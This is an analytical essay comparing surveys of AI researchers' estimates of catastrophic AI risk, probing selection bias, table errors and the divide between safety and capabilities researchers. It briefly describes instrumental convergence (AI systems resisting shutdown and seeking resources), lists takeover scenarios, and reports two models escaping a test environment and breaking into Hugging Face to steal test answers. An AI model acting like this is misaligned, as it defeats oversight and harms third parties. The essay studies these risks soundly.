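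The survey also provides limited evidence about long experience, because the median respondent had spent five years in their main area of AI. Comparing respondents by time in the field therefore largely means comparing people near the start of their careers with people a few years ahead of them. About 1,700 people gave usable forecasts for HLMI, so a strong effect of experience on when people expect HLMI would probably have shown up. A weak effect, or one confined to the few respondents with decades of experience, could easily have been missed.

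The survey's earlier rounds give some indirect evidence on risk. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in the 2016 survey, and it was still 5% in 2023. At least half of the 2023 respondents had started work in their main area after the 2016 survey. If these newcomers were far more or far less worried than established researchers, their arrival should have moved the median, unless the established researchers' views had shifted in the opposite direction. So the gap between the two groups is probably not enormous. But the median is too coarse to rule out a modest gap, just as it could hide one between employers.

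A direct comparison of junior and senior researchers would need to account for where they studied. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates had a median estimate of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice that of respondents from North America or Europe. Suppose, hypothetically, that Asian graduates put the risk at 20% on average and everyone else at 14%, regardless of experience. If 60% of junior researchers and 30% of senior ones had studied in Asia, the juniors would average 17.6% and the seniors 15.8%. An analyst who ignored region would wrongly conclude that experience lowers people's estimates.

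Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of technical engagement, because they rise with age and depend on how fashionable a person's subfield is. A young researcher with one famous paper on language models can have more citations than a professor who has spent thirty years on automated planning. An analysis that uses both citations and years in the field could at least distinguish influential people from those who have simply had long careers.

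### Older surveys and newer ones

Two other surveys from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI and machine-learning researchers, including some who had answered ESPAI in 2016. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that these researchers' median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2%. The 2022 ESPAI median was 5%, on a similar but not identical question. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that Zhang's respondents were also notably optimistic about how human-level AI would affect society.

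These researchers were optimistic, but most still wanted more work on safety. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which draws on the same survey, 68% wanted the field to give AI safety higher priority, up from 47% in the 2016 ESPAI. The questionnaire described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. A researcher could therefore want more safety work because of unreliable medical software, for example, without considering extinction.

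Zhang and colleagues' survey, *Forecasting AI Progress*, recontacted earlier respondents, so it could have tracked how their views changed as they gained experience. Its summary instead reports that researchers first contacted in 2019 had similar expectations about the progress of advanced AI to those of the 2016 respondents. Like ESPAI's result on time in the field, this result is about timing.

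The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey, by Julian Michael and colleagues, covered researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) reports that 36% of 327 respondents from the Association for Computational Linguistics agreed that a catastrophe on the level of nuclear war was a plausible consequence of AI, and 58% considered artificial general intelligence a concern. These percentages combine all 327 respondents, so they cannot show whether experienced respondents agreed more often. They are also not risk estimates, because one person may call a 1% chance of catastrophe plausible while another may reserve the word for chances above 20%.

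AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", reports a more recent round of ESPAI from 2024. AI Impacts has also released a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code, so anyone with access to the individual answers could probably compare risk estimates by seniority without much work.

In November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, as Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*. This looks like a big change from 2023, though part of the difference could come from the wording or from who took part. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose a slower rate, 27%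 the current one and 38% a faster one. That question was about global progress in general, and someone who wants AI in medicine to speed up might still want the frontier companies to slow down.

Sandle's article presents the result as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. That is plausible, but support for a slowdown is a policy preference and can change without any change in risk estimates. A researcher who has put the chance of extinction at 5% since 2023 might have opposed a pause when human-level AI seemed decades away but support one now that AI systems do much of the research at the leading companies. Others may want a slowdown because they worry about jobs or cyberattacks. An overall majority also doesn't show whether support was higher among researchers with long careers.

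### Who does not answer

In 2023, 85% of the people ESPAI reached did not take part, so its medians could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to respond. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he declined because many of the questions came from the perspective of people who fear existential risk.

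AI Impacts replies that most people could not have known what the questions were about. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see at most three pages, only the third of which mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. If questions about extinction put sceptics off, more of them would probably have quit when they reached those questions.

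That argument works well for people who opened the survey without knowing its contents, but less well for someone like Dietterich, who already had a view of the survey and could refuse on seeing the invitation. AI Impacts accepts that some researchers do this. It mentions a tiny informal poll in which such objections accounted for about 10% of non-respondents, but it thinks the true share is lower and that even 10% would have little effect.

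The arithmetic supports AI Impacts here, though not by a wide margin. About 15,700 people did not respond. If 10% of them were objectors, that would be about 1,570 people, or 8.5% of everyone reached. If every objector would have put the risk at zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the people who answered, the true median would be the answer at about the 45th percentile of the existing responses. AI Impacts says that answer is still 5% on the extinction questions. On the question about HLMI's long-run effects, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. The median there would fall below 5% only if objectors made up about 16% of non-respondents and all held estimates below 5%.

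There is probably also some bias in the other direction. AI Impacts says that people who work on AI safety are often enthusiastic about the survey, and that a handful wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. It uses the 10.3% of respondents who called the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest to estimate an upper limit on their number. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, 53% of the remaining respondents did too. Combining this with the 1,570 objectors would lower the share to about 48% and the median to just below 5%. Both assumptions are extreme, so the median would probably have been close to 5% if everyone had responded. People who had given the subject little or no thought, and so had little reason to seek out a survey about it, also had a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

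Grace and her team also looked up the backgrounds of many people who had not responded. In the 2025 peer-reviewed version of their paper, they report that most groups took part at similar rates. According to AI Impacts, women responded at about 66% of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate. They gave higher risk estimates, so including more of them would have slightly raised the survey's risk estimates.

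Even if senior and junior researchers responded to a survey at the same rate, comparing their answers could be misleading. Among those who didn't respond, the senior researchers might be mostly sceptics with strong opinions about the survey, and the junior ones mostly busy with a conference deadline. To rule this out, someone would have to persuade a random sample of non-respondents to answer one question about risk, then check whether the gap between respondents and non-respondents was larger among senior researchers than among junior ones.

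## Time spent on the arguments and familiarity with alignment concepts

Long experience in AI seems, if anything, to go with slightly less worry. The 2025 journal version of Grace and colleagues' ESPAI paper includes a breakdown by seniority that the 2024 preprint lacks. Of all respondents, 57.8% gave an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at least a 5% chance, compared with 51.4% of those with ten or more years in their current field and 48% of those with twenty or more. Citations made even less difference, as the share was 59% among researchers with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% among those with at least 10,000.

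In a large survey of AI researchers, respondents who said they had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median estimate of 9% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who answered "a little" or "very little". This is the most direct evidence from any large survey of AI researchers on whether people who have spent more time on the arguments worry more.

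The gap may be smaller than it looks, because round-number answers can exaggerate a difference between medians as well as hide one. If many people answered 5% or 10% and nobody answered in between, two groups could have medians of 5% and 10% even if the share answering 10% or more was 49% in one and 51% in the other. The median of 9% suggests that about half of the group who had thought more answered 10% or more.

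Respondents also rated for themselves how much they had thought about the subject, with no shared standard for the answers. An engineer whose colleagues often argue about extinction might call her 40 hours of thought "a little", while a computer vision professor might call five hours "a lot". Only 10.3% of respondents chose "a great deal", so most of those counted as having thought more about the subject probably chose the next answer down, "a lot", which is vaguer.

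Grace and colleagues warn against concluding that thinking about the subject raised respondents' estimates. They presume that thinking about a topic improves people's predictions, but note that being worried may lead people to think about it more. It would help to know why respondents had thought about the subject. If those who had to, for instance because they were assigned to teach a course on AI and society, also gave higher estimates than their colleagues, selection would be a less likely explanation.

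### An inconsistency in the survey's appendix

The same appendix seems to show a much larger difference on HLMI's long-run effects. Of those who had thought a lot, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But these percentages are inconsistent with the medians Grace and colleagues report on the same page.

| Outcome of HLMI | Thought about its impacts | Share giving it more than 10% | Median probability |
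|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad | Little | 34% | 5% |
| Extremely bad | A lot | 71% | 5% |
| Extremely good | Little | 68% | 10% |
| Extremely good | A lot | 41% | 15% |

Only the first row is consistent. If 71% of a group answered more than 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, not 5%. If only 41% did, the median cannot be 15%. The 68% in the third row also rules out a median of exactly 10%.

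The percentages are also inconsistent with the results for the whole sample, in which 37.8% of 2,704 people, or about 1,020, gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The appendix counts 1,113 people who had thought a lot about the subject and 621 who had thought little. If 71% of the first group and 34% of the second gave it that chance, as the table reports, they make up about 1,000 of the 1,020. That leaves about 20 among the other 970 respondents, most of whom presumably chose the middle answer about how much they had thought. It is hard to believe that only 2% of them were this worried when the shares in the other two groups were so much higher.

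Two simple errors could explain all of this. Someone may have swapped the 71% and the 41%, and written "more than 10%" instead of "10% or more", phrases that the paper uses interchangeably when it discusses extinction. With both errors corrected, every row would fit its median. The other 970 respondents would fit too, because about 37% of them would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. That is between the 34% of those who had thought less and the 41% of those who had thought more.

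This reconstruction is a guess, though it fixes a lot with one swap. The journal version reprints both sets of figures unchanged, and its discussion still relies on the claim that people who had thought more assigned higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone with Tom Adamczewski's code, described in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, could probably settle this in an afternoon.

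Until then, the 71% is not reliable enough to cite. The medians are milder. People who had thought more about the subject were no more worried about an extremely bad outcome from HLMI and somewhat more hopeful about an extremely good one. If the guess about the swap is right, they were also slightly more likely to give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Together with the medians of 9% and 5% for extinction, this suggests that thinking about the subject goes with a little more worry, and perhaps with more willingness to expect extreme outcomes, both good and bad.

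### Knowing the concepts

The time someone has spent thinking about a topic is a poor guide to what they have learned, so Field asked AI experts about specific concepts. The most important was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals might all try to stay switched on, keep their goals unchanged, and gain money and computing power. These would help a system cure a disease as much as they would help it win at chess. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued this in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008).

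A program that translates one sentence and then stops gains nothing by resisting shutdown. Even for systems that plan further ahead, it is unclear how strong the tendency to resist would be and whether training could remove it.

Field asked people to rate their familiarity with four safety concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". According to the abstract, 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results 21% claimed to know it well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. The share who had never heard of the concept or had heard only its name was 33% for the alignment problem, 58% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people), and 77% for coherent extrapolated volition (a proposal that AI systems should pursue what humanity would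 want if it were wiser and better informed).

The sample was small and unusual. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% replied. Only about 9% of the respondents were safety researchers, and most of those came from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which also funded the survey. Field's averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh (1.57, for example, is 11/7), so they seem to come from just seven people. The industry averages seem to come from fourteen.

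The table gives each group's average agreement with nine statements, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree".

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
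| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

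Even with only seven safety researchers, the difference on whether people overstate the risks is too large to dismiss as chance. But the seven had chosen to apply for a fellowship in AI safety, and may have read the same syllabus and attended the same seminars, so their answers are weak evidence of what safety researchers elsewhere think.

None of these statements measures how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% might agree that people overstate the risk if her colleagues say 50%, and disagree if they say zero. Most academics and industry researchers also thought their profession should be concerned, which means many of those who found the warnings exaggerated did not find them absurd.

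### How strong is the link?

Across the whole sample, people who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was modest (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variance in people's answers. If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.40 to −0.05.

Most of the correlation could come from the seven safety researchers, who know the terms of their field and worry about its subject. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on a familiarity scale from 0 to 4 and everyone else averaged 1.1, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.3 across the sample. Even if familiarity had nothing to do with worry among everyone else, the difference between the two groups' actual answers about overstated risk would produce a correlation of about −0.2 across the whole sample. These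 familiarity averages are invented, but they are consistent with the shares that Field reports.

Another result suggests that the safety researchers don't account for the whole difference. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. None of the seven safety researchers can have agreed, because their average of 1.29 is too low for even one of them to have answered 4 or 5. If all seven knew the term, removing them would raise the 15% to a little over 20%, still about half the figure for everyone else. But that would leave fewer than twenty people in the group, so the difference could easily be chance.

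The most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the standard concepts of machine learning itself. The safety researchers also knew these concepts less well than the others did, especially difficult ones such as Markov random fields, a way of representing which variables directly affect one another. Field's explanation is that concerned people think more about future systems than about the failures of existing ones. The fellows may also have been younger than the academics and have trained when courses concentrated on neural networks. If technical engagement is measured by knowledge of machine learning, the less engaged respondents were slightly more worried.

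### A short reading experiment

Field also tested whether reading about AI risk changed people's minds. Participants rated the nine statements, read one randomly assigned passage and rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about the dangers of technology. One was an excerpt from Stuart Russell about alignment, another was from a Bill Joy essay mostly about technologies other than AI, and the third was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The fourth passage, used as a baseline, was a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

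Readers became very slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They found Russell's excerpt the most plausible, but it did not clearly change their views more than the other excerpts did.

Field interprets the result as a sign that experts hold one of two stable worldviews, in which AI is either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. This is hard to reconcile with Field's other suggestion, that sceptics are unworried mainly because they don't know the safety literature, since an introduction to the arguments should then have changed at least some of their minds.

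The experiment was too small to count heavily against either idea. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage. If individual shifts on the five-point scale had a standard deviation of 0.8, the true effects of two passages would have to differ by about 0.7 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is a lot to expect from less than five minutes' reading. Many participants had probably also heard Russell's basic point before, even if they had never learned the vocabulary. Other persuasion experiments are better suited to showing the effect of longer exposure to the arguments.

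### What a vocabulary test measures

A correlation between knowing a term and holding a belief doesn't show whether the knowledge led to the belief. People who can explain what a trine is (a particular angle between two planets) are much more likely than others to believe in astrology, but teaching astronomers the word would convert very few of them. People who can explain herd immunity are probably more favourable to vaccination, and their knowledge may well be part of the reason.

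"Instrumental convergence" could resemble the astrological term "trine" because it circulates mainly among people who already take AI risk seriously. Researchers learn it through those people's forums, reading groups and fellowships, so knowing it may reflect whom they spend time with. Omohundro wrote of "drives", so someone who learned the argument from him might not recognise the later name.

About 51% of Field's respondents agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs, but only 21% claimed to know instrumental convergence, the concept behind that prediction, well or fairly well. At least 30% of the sample must therefore have agreed with the prediction without claiming much knowledge of the concept. In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument about misdirected goals in ordinary language, and 54% of respondents called it a very important problem or one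 of the most important in the field.

Experts can also use an idea without knowing the term for it. In Field's survey, 43% of respondents had never heard of empirical risk minimisation or had heard only the name. It means choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data, which is roughly what most people do when they train models. Respondents' unfamiliarity with the term is therefore not good evidence that they don't understand how to train a model.

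There is still a reasonable case for treating familiarity with the vocabulary as a sign of knowledge. Specialists name the ideas they use often, and much of the argument that we could lose control of AI depends on instrumental convergence. Anyone who has read a serious account of that argument has probably seen the term, while someone who has never seen it may not have considered why a system would resist being switched off. Field quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares AI researchers without safety training to software developers who are not cybersecurity experts. The comparison is fair but limited, because AI safety specialists can't prove their skill the way cybersecurity experts can by breaking into a system.

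The safety researchers scored only 0.36 points higher than academics on the statement about self-preservation, but the groups differed by 1.6 points on whether people can always turn AIs off and by 1.2 on whether existing methods can produce AGI. If people had become worried by learning about instrumental convergence, one would expect the largest gap to be on self-preservation, which the concept predicts. Some respondents may have disliked the claim that such drives emerge "spontaneously", and seven people's answers can't settle much. Still, the groups seem to disagree less about whether advanced AI would try to preserve itself than about whether it is coming soon and whether anyone could stop it.

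In a survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of 671 AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have had the general public in mind rather than alignment researchers. Still, a vocabulary test made up only of safety terms can't detect misunderstandings of AI research.

Surveys can avoid obscure terms by asking people to rate their general familiarity with AI safety. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 524 researchers in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Only 3% were "not familiar at all", while 15% were "very familiar", which the questionnaire defined as having worked on the topic. Familiarity with safety and wanting the field to give it higher priority both predicted support for pre-publication review, in which institutions discuss the ethics of releasing research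 before they publish it. But the top of this familiarity scale measures people's jobs as much as their knowledge, and safety researchers would naturally favour policies that give weight to their work. The questionnaire also defined safety so broadly that someone could be very familiar with it without having thought about extinction.

A better test would measure understanding directly. Researchers could ask people to name the assumptions that instrumental convergence depends on and write the strongest case for and against it. Convinced and sceptical judges could grade the answers without knowing what the writers believed. The hypothetical sceptic with 2,000 hours of reading should do well on such a test, and an enthusiast who knows only the slogans should not. If high scorers outside safety jobs still gave higher risk estimates than low scorers, it would be much harder to attribute the correlation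 to their social circles.

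## Alignment researchers compared with other AI researchers

Whether someone works on AI safety predicts their view of the danger much better than how long they have worked in AI does. In Field's survey, the differences between safety researchers, academics and industry researchers account for roughly a fifth of the variance in answers about whether catastrophic risks are overstated. In the 2023 ESPAI, whether respondents had at least ten years in their field accounts for under 2% of the variance in whether they gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

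The comparison is rough, because the two surveys asked different questions and Field's average for safety researchers seems to be based on seven people. The share of the variance that the gap explains, a fifth, also depends on how many safety researchers are in the sample. They made up about 9% of Field's respondents, and if they had made up 1%, the same gap would have explained only 2% or 3% of the variance. The two groups can therefore differ widely while most of the disagreement within AI remains unexplained, because most AI researchers work on other things and disagree with one another.

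Field did not ask for probabilities. Three other surveys asked people who work on AI risk to give them, but none asked capabilities researchers the same question. Any comparison with ESPAI therefore mixes differences between respondents with differences between questions.

### Three surveys of people who work on AI risk

In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 (56%) answered. Most recipients worked at one of about a dozen organisations, including the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI. They intended the survey for people who had already worked out their own views on existential risk.

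The main question was how likely an existential catastrophe due to AI was, at any point in the future. An existential catastrophe meant either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent loss of most of its potential for a good future. It was due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently, so a nuclear war that AI helped cause would count. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%. For the next fifty years, the median was 5% and the mean was 12%.

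Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, ran a shorter survey in May 2021. He wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind and three other organisations to pass the survey on to colleagues who worked on long-term AI risk. It reached about 117 people, of whom 44 (38%) replied. The two questions asked how likely the future's overall value was to be "drastically less than it could have been", first because of "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and then because of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. The medians were 20% and 30%, and the means about 30% and 40%.

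The most recent of the three surveys dates from February 2026. It covers 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security who agreed to have their answers published. The summit is a small meeting that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in the field. They answered the question "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The question does not mention AI, so their estimates cover all causes, including pandemics and nuclear war. The median was 25% and the mean 34%.

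| Survey | Outcome | Time limit | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | None | 10% | 23% |
| Carlier, Clarke and Schuett, 2020 | The same | 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | None | 30% | 40% |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | 25% | 34% |
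| ESPAI, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% | 16.2% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | The same | 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Safety researchers look either much more worried than other AI researchers or hardly more worried, depending on which rows you compare. The median in Bensinger's survey is six times the median in ESPAI. But the 2020 respondents' answers for the next fifty years are close to those ESPAI's respondents gave for the next hundred. The difference in survey dates probably matters less than it seems, at least for AI researchers in general, whose median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023.

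The gap between the two older surveys is harder to explain, because many of the same organisations received both. Bensinger's second question was also narrower than the one Carlier and colleagues asked. It excluded deliberate use of AI to do harm, so it should have produced lower answers, but its median was three times as high.

The two surveys' results differ partly because different people replied. Five of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked were at MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the earlier survey. Those five averaged 80% on his second question, but without them the overall mean would still have been about 35%. Bensinger suggested that some respondents may have been influenced by knowing that he considered the risk high. The earlier survey had people choose from a list of percentages, with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers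 seem more normal. Whatever the explanation, the median in a survey of safety researchers can evidently be 10% or 30% for reasons that have little to do with how much they know.

For the same reason, the 2026 median of 25% is poor evidence that safety specialists have become more worried since 2020. The 2026 survey had different respondents, and its question was about a different outcome, from any cause.

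### Disagreement among safety specialists

The 2026 answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The middle half fell between 14% and 50%, and nine of the 59 respondents answered 70% or more. Bensinger's respondents were further apart, with one answering about 2% to both of his questions and another answering 98% and 96%.

Some of this disagreement was between employees of different organizations. On Bensinger's second question in 2021, respondents from OpenAI averaged about 21%, compared with 80% at MIRI. That gap is based on only a handful of people, but it is more than twice the gap between the mean of his whole sample and ESPAI's mean.

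Insiders were not especially good at guessing their colleagues' views either. In 2017 Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put more than 10% on a claim close to his first question. When he asked four years later, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations (58%) gave it more than 10%, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. He thought the result cast some doubt on his original guess, though views may have changed in between.

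Respondents also understood the questions differently. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the second question but added that the answer would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. In 2026, one respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad.

Carlier and colleagues also asked respondents to assume that AI had caused a catastrophe and to estimate the chance of each of five scenarios, and of "other scenarios". The five were a single hostile system that quickly takes over the world, many systems that seek influence and then turn on people, systems that steadily pursue the wrong measurable targets, war, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate for each of the five was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%. Every scenario received an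 estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent. Respondents' median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

This is mild evidence against the idea that safety researchers all repeat one story they learned from the same book, since they would then probably agree on how a catastrophe would happen. They may still share an assumption that most of the scenarios depend on, such as that AI systems will become capable enough to overpower people. The typical respondent gave a combined 50% to the three scenarios in which AI systems themselves pursue the wrong goals.

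### The guest list and the memos

A critic of the 2026 survey said its organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, circulated memos by prominent members of that community, polled them, and then presented the result as the opinion of the field's leaders. He guessed that the invitees represented about 30% of thinking on existential risk and AI safety. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading them.

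The objection about the memos is stronger for some survey questions than for others. Several memos argued for more work on the danger that people will use AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for that work. A few days' reading could easily change someone's view of where additional funding should go. It is less likely to have greatly changed estimates of the probability of extinction or disempowerment among people who had thought about the subject for years.

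The choice of guests is a bigger problem for the risk estimates. People rarely become leaders in existential risk if they think the risk is negligible, and an organiser looking for such leaders has little reason to invite someone who studied the arguments, was unconvinced and went back to computer vision. A second critic thought the meeting drew mainly on one of several camps, with the others including MIRI, campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers, though an attendee estimated that about half of the camps on the critic's list were decently represented. A different group of equally expert guests might have given a median estimate of 10% or 50%.

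### Company researchers and academics

Field and colleagues grouped the AI researchers they interviewed by employer rather than by specialism. Of the 25 interviewees, seven worked at frontier companies, four had done so previously, and nine were academics. The other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

It is hard to generalise from the twenty participants who named automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, because of how the team recruited them. The team invited 182 people. Of those who accepted, seven were found by searching for publications with terms such as "intelligence explosion", and eight through conference workshops on related subjects. The other ten came through professional contacts or recommendations from earlier participants. The team had asked those participants to suggest people who might have thought deeply about the topic or might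 disagree with them. A researcher who writes about self-improving AI is more likely than most to think it important, whether as a danger or an opportunity. The interviewers also did not ask for a probability of catastrophe, so someone could name automation as the most urgent AI risk and still consider all AI risks small.

Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated research through gradual improvements in coding, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Everyone at a frontier company reported regular discussions of automated research at work, and one praised the company's leaders for raising it themselves. Among the academics, one doctoral student said that people who brought it up risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described scepticism as part of academic culture.

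Participants' explanations for the divide involved learning, selection and incentives. A former company researcher said people inside the companies had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Others said "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies. Sceptics pointed out that companies answer to investors and so have reason to exaggerate what their systems will do. Participants also reported that their colleagues tended to think as they did, which would follow from any of the three explanations.

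Events since the interviews support the company researchers on at least one point. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic published research arguing that its Claude models already wrote most of the code merged into its codebase. Writing code is only part of research, but it was the first step that most participants had expected. This gives some support to the view that the company researchers learned something from their proximity, at least about how fast AI would progress, but it does not show that they were right about what would happen afterwards.

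### The people who signed *Pacing the Frontier*

Many signatories of the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* build AI capabilities, which makes it harder to attribute concern about AI entirely to who chooses a career in safety. On 28 July, the list included OpenAI's pretraining systems lead, several other members of its pretraining staff, and the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as well as many alignment researchers. Recruiters and sales staff also signed, so the list is not limited to researchers.

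The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause".

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi thinks the letter's drafters deliberately let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the danger. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful. He preferred having a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

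In a rough calculation quoted in the blog, Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by LinkedIn's count of its employees. He estimated that 9.8% had signed at Anthropic (546 of 5,567), 3.3% at OpenAI (350 of 10,473) and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind (199 of 10,219), or about 4% overall.

These rates are better than a bare count but hard to interpret. The denominators include lawyers and accountants, so the rate among people who train models could be much higher. For Google, the numerator and denominator don't seem to cover the same people, because at least one signatory works in its cloud business and 10,219 is far too few for the whole company. The calculation can't show whether DeepMind's staff signed at a higher or lower rate than other Google employees.

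Even an exact signing rate would not measure concern, because those who didn't sign could have almost any level of worry. If 40 of a company's 1,000 researchers signed, the other 960 might think the danger imaginary, but they might also have missed the statement, dislike petitions, or find this one too weak. Nate Soares of MIRI criticised it for understating the danger, and an employee who agreed with him could have refused to sign for that reason.

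The differences between companies are no easier to interpret. Anthropic's staff signed at three times the rate of OpenAI's, which may be because they are more worried or because their chief executive signed. Signing hardly required most employees to defy their employer. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

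Recent news probably mattered as well. The statement came out shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Some signatories may have been reacting to this public incident rather than to anything they had learned from building models.

The statement therefore shows that some people who build capabilities, including some of the most senior, are seriously concerned. It cannot show whether they are more or less worried than alignment researchers, or whether concern rises with rank. Jacob Coxon, who signed it before resigning from Anthropic in September, said that senior employees were more concerned than junior ones, TechSpot reported. That is one insider's impression, and ESPAI found a slight tendency for people with long careers to worry less,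 though seniority in a company is not the same as years in a field.

### What specialism explains

A typical safety researcher's estimate is probably two to six times that of a typical AI researcher, though the two groups' estimates overlap a great deal. Selection alone could produce a difference of that size. In the 2023 ESPAI, one in ten respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 25% or more. If safety organisations recruited only from that tenth, their staff's median estimate would be at least 25%, as high as the median at the 2026 summit, before any of them had worked on alignment.

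Learning could produce the same figures if recruits' estimates started at 5% and rose to 25% after they saw how hard it is to make a model do what its developers intend. None of the three surveys recorded people's estimates from before they joined the field, so the surveys cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

Recruiting through networks makes the problem worse. A contact at a safety organisation forwards a questionnaire to people she thinks of as working on AI risk. She will probably not send it to a former colleague who decided the arguments were weak and left, or to an engineer who makes medical software more reliable and never thinks about extinction. The invented sceptic with 2,000 hours of reading would have received none of the three surveys, even though her answer would help show how studying the arguments affects people who are free to reject them. A high response rate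 does not fix this, because it only counts people who were sent the survey.

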